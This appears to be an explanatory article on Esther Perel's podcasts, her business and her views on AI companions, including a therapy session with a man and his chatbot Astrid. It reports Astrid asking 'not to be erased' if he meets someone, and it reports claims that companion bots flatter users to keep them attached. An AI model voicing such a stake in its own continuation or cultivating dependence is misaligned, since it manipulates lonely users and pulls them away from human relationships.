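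The couples therapist Alicia Muñoz told Archer that podcast sessions in general leave no time to build the trust that treatment most depends on. The host also has fewer chances to check how a client has taken something painful. Perel told Audible that her sessions were "not therapy, but a therapeutic conversation", and told Broadly that she is "very happy with beginnings". Both remarks lower expectations, but she and Miller also call the recordings therapy sessions, and the opening of *Can Our Love Survive Our Differences?*, a later episode, describes each one as "a one-time counseling session".

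Her producers have since acknowledged the problem more openly. In *Behind the Session*, Baker introduces a bonus conversation about a couple who were disappointed with their session. Baker compares ordinary therapy to a sculptor returning to the same clay for months, and Perel responds to the couple's criticism. Esther Perel's *Behind the Scenes* also offers follow-up conversations with guests months after their sessions. Both are for paying subscribers, so listeners to the free episodes alone may never learn how a couple fared.

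Archer also worries that listeners may come to expect quick solutions, although few problems can be solved in an hour. Lyon defends Perel on this point by contrasting her with therapists on TikTok, who offer general lessons to everyone, while Perel speaks only to the couple in front of her. That is true of the session, but Perel and Miller encourage listeners to use the podcast "as a map" for their own difficult conversations, though the producers warn that each episode captures only one moment in a couple's story. Listeners can safely borrow a question from Perel, but they should not decide whether to stay or leave based on what she told somebody else.

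### The business around the podcasts

Perel now has a media company, a team and several products. Since 2021 she has sold card games that prompt players to tell stories. In 2025 she partnered with Culture Amp, which makes software for surveying employees, and with the dating app Hinge.

She also fills concert halls. Psychotherapy Networker's *The Esther Perel Phenomenon* (2024) describes an evening in Washington on an eight-stop American tour, which her website advertised as "a 3,000-person group date". She asked people in the dark hall to switch on their phone lights if sex had been a forbidden subject in their childhood, then if someone had abused them, then if there had been infidelity in the family. Hundreds of lights came on. When the audience asked for advice, she said she offered "invitations" rather than tips.

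Bill Doherty, a family therapist interviewed for the article, accepts that therapists should have a public role. But he thinks audiences once admired figures such as Minuchin for methods that others could learn, and now admire charisma. His point applies to Perel at least in part, since she says she has no set model.

In July 2026 Apple TV announced *The Last Person on Earth*, an eight-episode series in which Perel and a team pair single people who seem to be opposites and send them somewhere remote and romantic. It is Apple's first dating show, according to Cobb's *Apple TV Is Making Its First Dating Show* (2026). In the press release, reproduced in The Futon Critic's *Apple TV Announces New Dating Documentary Series* (2026), Perel says that "desire is fueled by otherness". This stretches her theory, because her first book applied the idea to couples who already knew each other well. It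 gives little reason to expect that strangers with opposite tastes will suit each other. Perel will also appear on camera, which she once avoided, though as a matchmaker rather than as the couples' therapist.

Perel therefore earns money from technology companies while criticising what technology does to relationships. On the 2024 tour she condemned "emotional capitalism", in which people swipe through possible partners and ghost them. The next year she was working with a dating app. Her criticism may still be right, and a company that hires her may act on it. But she has a financial interest in people believing that well-designed products, including her own, can bring them closer.

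## How did she come to speak about AI, and what does she say?

In March 2023 Perel told an audience at the South by Southwest festival (SXSW) about a chatbot that imitated her. A man had trained an "AI Esther" on her podcast and used it to help him cope with a break-up, Women's Agenda reports in *The perils of the other 'AI'*. Perel heard about it from a friend.

Perel said that part of her was flattered and part of her "felt plagiarised". She worried about the clinical and ethical implications, but mostly she was fascinated. The man thought AI Esther was better than the original, and Perel could see why. It was always available, whereas she is often forgetful and may still be thinking about an earlier session. Its answers impressed her, though she found them generic. She worried more about how such a tool would change what people expect of each other, since humans are "not automatically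 available to soothe you". She compared it to junk food, which people welcomed as cheap and convenient long before they understood the harm.

### What "artificial intimacy" meant in 2023

The talk was mostly about phones rather than chatbots. In Giddy's *Psychotherapist Esther Perel Reviews the Other AI*, Perel describes artificial intimacy as what happens when people are supposedly together but not present. A year later, again at SXSW, she gave a fuller definition on Brené Brown's podcast Unlocking Us, saying that artificial intimacy covers "pseudo experiences" that should feel real but don't. Her example was telling a friend something deeply personal while the friend mutters "uh-huh". She likened the result to "ambiguous loss", the psychologist Pauline Boss's term for grief over someone who is there in body but not in mind, such as a parent with Alzheimer's disease.

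To show how much attention matters, Perel had played the 2023 audience a film of the developmental psychologist Ed Tronick's "still face" experiment. A mother plays with her baby, then stops responding and keeps her face blank. The baby smiles, reaches out and loses its composure, all within about 30 seconds. It recovers once she responds again. Perel thinks adults do something similar to each other when they look at their phones over dinner. The comparison is imperfect, because an adult, unlike a baby, can ask a friend to put the phone away.

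The rest of Perel's argument was about friction, her word for the doubt, conflict and inconvenience of dealing with other people. She said that apps that remove it are "atrophying the social muscles" that relationships need. She mentioned a man who spent more time trying to beat a dating app's algorithm than going on dates. She also called friction an ingredient of eroticism, which fits her older view that desire needs some distance.

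Others used the phrase "artificial intimacy" before Perel. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's attachments to machines for decades, published an essay in The New York Times in 2018 called "There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy". The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks used the phrase as the title of a 2021 book on virtual friends, digital lovers and matchmaking algorithms. Turkle still uses it for machines, as in *Artificial Intimacy*, an October 2026 interview from the Future of Life Institute. The career timeline on Perel's website describes her as "one of the first" to engage the public on what technology does to relationships, a generous description given how long Turkle has been doing so.

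Perel's use of the phrase has since moved closer to Turkle's. The two meanings describe almost opposite problems, because a distracted friend gives too little attention, while a chatbot gives as much as anyone could want, though there may be nobody giving it. One problem may lead to the other, since someone used to distracted friends could find a chatbot more attractive.

In August 2023 Perel discussed AI therapists with Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology design. According to the center's *Esther Perel on Artificial Intimacy* (2023), many clients like therapy bots but may lower their expectations to match what the bots can provide, and companies could instead design products that bring people together in person.

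### The session with Astrid

On 16 March 2026 Perel released *My AI Loves Me Better Than Anyone Ever Could*, an episode of *Where Should We Begin?* with a man and his AI companion, Astrid. She called the session one of her "threshold moments", when something new in society first came up in her practice, like her first sessions on IVF, surrogacy or polyamory. She also expected that the conversation might seem archaic within one to three years.

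The man is a data scientist who works with machine learning. A few weeks earlier he had set up a personal assistant, Astrid, to help organise his life, especially his plan to move to another country. He gave it his notes on his life, thoughts and feelings. Astrid began calling him "partner", which he first took to mean a business partner. Soon he was talking to it from the time he woke up until he went to sleep. He told Perel that he understood how such systems were programmed but had fallen for this one anyway.

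His history helps explain why. He misses most social cues, is afraid to approach women, and has only had relationships with people who told him outright that they liked him. The longest lasted eight years, half of it at a distance, and his girlfriend never gave him a clear reason for ending it. A relationship conducted through messages was therefore familiar to him. Most of all, he missed being able to lie on the couch with Astrid and watch Netflix.

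Perel pointed out that Astrid couldn't leave him, lie to him or fall in love with somebody else. He was less sure, because he feared that something he said might change how Astrid responded. He had also tried to give Astrid more independence, and said, in Perel's own vocabulary, that he was trying "to find the otherness in her".

Astrid took part through voice messages. The man recorded questions and played the replies aloud. In the first, Astrid said that "something in me notices the absence" when he disappeared for hours. Later messages described late-night research into knitting patterns and Sami singing, supposedly out of curiosity. He choked up as he listened. Perel compared his reaction to hearing a love song, which can stir a person's own longing whatever the singer feels. The comparison is sensible, because a language model that has learned from human writing and can draw on a man's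 private notes can produce moving declarations whether or not it feels anything.

The man and Astrid had prepared questions together. Astrid's main one drew on the idea in *Mating in Captivity* that familiarity kills desire by removing distance. Distance is built into their relationship because one of them has no body, so Astrid asked, "Is our distance a gift, or a grief, or somehow both?"

Perel did not really answer it. She said her biggest hope was that he would one day crave touch enough to want another person beside him. But her theory does offer an answer. In her book, the distance that sustains desire comes from a partner's separate life, with friends, memories and wishes that the other doesn't control. Astrid was distant in a different sense, because it had no body, but the man had chosen its tools, supplied its memories and built it around his goals.

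When he asked what would count as love, Perel said that if love is a feeling, his was as real as anyone's, but if it is "an encounter between two subjectivities", with uncertainty, ethics and touch, he was having a different experience. He replied that these might be criteria for human love only, and she agreed that they didn't apply to Astrid.

Perel asked whether Astrid ever told him to go and meet people. It didn't, and although his therapist did, his outings had been disappointing. "You have to program that," Perel told him. She said Astrid should tell him that he had a great deal to offer the world, and should be pleased and curious if he met someone. He objected that he wanted Astrid to be its own person, and Perel answered that if he didn't program it, somebody else would.

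He then asked Astrid what would happen if he met a woman. The reply was that his life shouldn't be smaller because of Astrid, but that Astrid would want "not to be erased" and to remain part of his life. Perel said afterwards that the answer gave her chills. She saw "the oldest human triangle" forming, with the chatbot as the third party.

A chatbot held the man's attention during the session. At the end, he thanked Perel for keeping him grounded and said he didn't know what he wanted to do. In her closing commentary, Perel said that he seemed to be going further into a soothing world and that nothing she could say to him could compete with it. "I was jealous," she said. Three years earlier, she had asked whether AI Esther was better than she was.

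Perel also felt some of the pull herself. Thomason reports in *Esther Perel on AI Intimacy* that she began the two-hour session by calling Astrid "it", then switched to "her" and finally to "you". At the end, she thanked Astrid and said she had learned a lot. Speaking to Astrid this way was courteous to the man and probably encouraged him to speak freely, but it may also have strengthened the illusion that worried her.

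### What she thinks a companion lacks

Perel's most basic objection is that an AI companion has no body. She calls a relationship with a chatbot "purely linguistic" and says that most communication happens through touch, gesture, rhythm and voice, in interview remarks quoted in the Australian Psychological Society's *The rise of AI-human intimacy in therapy*. She expects everything to change once AIs have senses and bodies. The man's longing for company on the couch supports her objection, but his years of long-distance love show that words alone can sustain a relationship for a long time. Perel herself had one couple, Martha and Philip, email each other as part of their therapy, though they also lived together.

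She also says that love has an ethical code, and that AI neutralises it. Thomason quotes her as saying that an AI companion has no history or conscience and "can't break your heart". The man did feel obligations towards Astrid, and thought it would be unfair to delete it if he grew tired of it. Perel told him he could say goodbye, as a reader does on finishing a good book. But only his conscience held him to those obligations, whereas a human girlfriend could have argued with him, told her friends or walked out.

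Her third objection is commercial. She told the man that somebody else made money every time he and Astrid communicated, and has said elsewhere that a bot is "programmed as a business product to keep you involved with it". A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) makes the same case against romance chatbots, because users who grow more attached are more likely to stay and pay. The argument is strong for apps sold as girlfriends and boyfriends, but weaker for Astrid, because the man set out to build an assistant and partly shaped it himself. A company may have earned money from the underlying model without intending the romance.

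Perel has at times weakened her case by treating computers as incapable of nuance. In 2023 she said that reducing complex issues "to zeros and ones" had made people more black and white, and in 2024 she told Brown that relationship questions, unlike those of machines, often have no either/or answer. But a chatbot's answers aren't binary just because computers store information as ones and zeros. Asked about a rival, for example, Astrid gave two conflicting reactions and added that "both things are true". Perel has allowed for change, saying in 2026 that technical solutions and emotional dilemmas were incompatible "at least for now".

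### A teddy bear or a rival?

Perel does not tell people to give up their AI companions. In All in the Mind's *Couples therapy with an AI partner?* (2026), an Australian radio interview from the month before the episode came out, she discussed treating them as "transitional objects". The British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott used this term for an object, such as a blanket or teddy bear, that comforts a small child when the mother is away. The child treats it as partly alive and partly under their control, and gradually loses interest in it as relationships with other people develop.

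On this view, Astrid could help a man who had been badly hurt to trust again by letting him practise. But Perel told the actress Gwyneth Paltrow, in the podcast interview that Thomason describes, that if the tool becomes a replacement, "it's going to isolate them from people." Perel ended the session with Astrid unsure which was happening.

One weakness of the comparison is that a teddy bear doesn't flatter a child or ask to be kept, and nobody earns more if the child stays attached to it. Astrid's stated wish "not to be erased" is what one would least want from a transitional object. Perel's advice to reprogram Astrid makes sense as an attempt to turn it back into one. But the more the man directs Astrid's reactions, the less it can offer the encounter with another mind that he was looking for.

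Raquel Peel, an Australian psychologist who studies how people sabotage their relationships, is more hopeful about him. She told the Australian Psychological Society that she could see "numerous positives for this particular client". He seemed to need practice in basic relationship skills, and Astrid let him practise where little was at stake. Fears of intimacy and rejection, which might take a therapist several sessions to reach, came up at once. Peel thinks people who talk to an AI they have influenced are in dialogue with themselves, which can help them work out what they need from a partner. She would start to worry if the client stopped leaving home or seeing friends and family.

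Peel's reading explains why the session was useful, since Perel could watch the man's feelings instead of only hearing about them. It is less convincing about the skills he might gain. If he is in effect talking to himself, he can practise putting his feelings into words, but he gets little practice with people who are bored, busy or annoyed with him, whom he already finds disappointing.

*I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (2026), by two other relationship researchers, Marigold and Logel, describes how Denise Marigold, with her husband's approval, spent several weeks chatting with "Nate", a boyfriend she had made on the app Replika. Marigold is happily married and knew she was running a test, so her experience may differ from that of a lonely user.

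### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Perel's most testable claim is her warning that AI could become so soothing and flattering that "real relationships start to feel way too difficult by comparison". She made it in a Vanity Fair profile quoted in Elezea's *In the Age of AI, Esther Perel’s Relationship Counseling Is More Necessary* (2026).

Experimental results are mixed. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. People who used one daily for a week felt less lonely after their conversations.

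The MIT researchers Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn discuss the design of companion bots in the podcast episode *Echo Chambers of One*. In a longer study, reported in 2025, they and their colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less.

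That last result resembles Perel's warning, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have used it more. The two studies are also compatible, because a chatbot could comfort someone for an evening and still harm them over months. Neither study followed people who had fallen in love with a companion, so they offer little evidence about a case like Astrid's.

In the Vanity Fair profile, Perel suggests that loneliness often comes before the use of AI. She says people don't go from "thriving social relations" to talking to an AI, but are already isolated, spend most of their time at home and live through their phones. She thinks many of today's young adults never get desire started, whereas the couples in her first book struggled to keep it going. If she is right, removing the chatbot would not solve most of the problem.

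In her other interviews in 2026, Perel blames several causes at once. On the podcast Call Her Daddy (2026) in April, she argued that people get such certain recommendations from their phones about where to eat and what to watch that they begin to want the same predictability from a date. In *20 Questions*, a Playboy interview published on 3 December, Taylor (2026) asked whether the internet alone had made people less kind. Perel said it was mixed up with a habit of treating partners as products. When Taylor asked why intimacy still feels so difficult, Perel pointed first to the way most American boys and girls grow up apart. These social explanations are plausible, but she offers them as observations, and their effects would be hard to separate.

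It is also unclear how common relationships like the one with Astrid are. The Australian Psychological Society cites a YouGov poll of 1,000 Australians from late 2025, in which one in seven people, and three in ten of Generation Z, said they could imagine falling in love with an AI robot. Those figures don't show how many people have done so. In the interview with Paltrow, Perel said that people send AI companions 700 million messages a week about personal and romantic matters. She may have misremembered the figure, since OpenAI said that 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the summer of 2025, for any purpose.

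### What she wants therapists and designers to do

Asked on All in the Mind whether she would advise clients against AI companions, Perel said, "You don't start there." She would first ask whether they have friends, whether they get out of the house, and whether anyone would miss them. If a client has consulted a chatbot, she wants therapists to ask what it said and how it helped, as they might with advice from an astrologer. She also offers to read the transcript.

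She also took the subject back to SXSW, where she recorded a live conversation with Spike Jonze on 14 March 2026, two days before the Astrid episode came out. Jonze directed *Her*, a 2013 film about a man in love with an operating system. SXSW's *Love, Loneliness and AI with Esther Perel and Spike Jonze* (2026) describes the event as building on the session with Astrid. Jonze was later blunter than Perel usually is. He told a software conference that AIs which pretend to be human are "manipulative", according to Gizmodo.

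Perel does not seem to have taken a public position on AI regulation, or on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Her advice is mostly for users and their therapists, which limits what it can achieve. A data scientist may be able to make his AI companion encourage him to go out and meet people, but most users can change theirs only as much as the company selling it allows.
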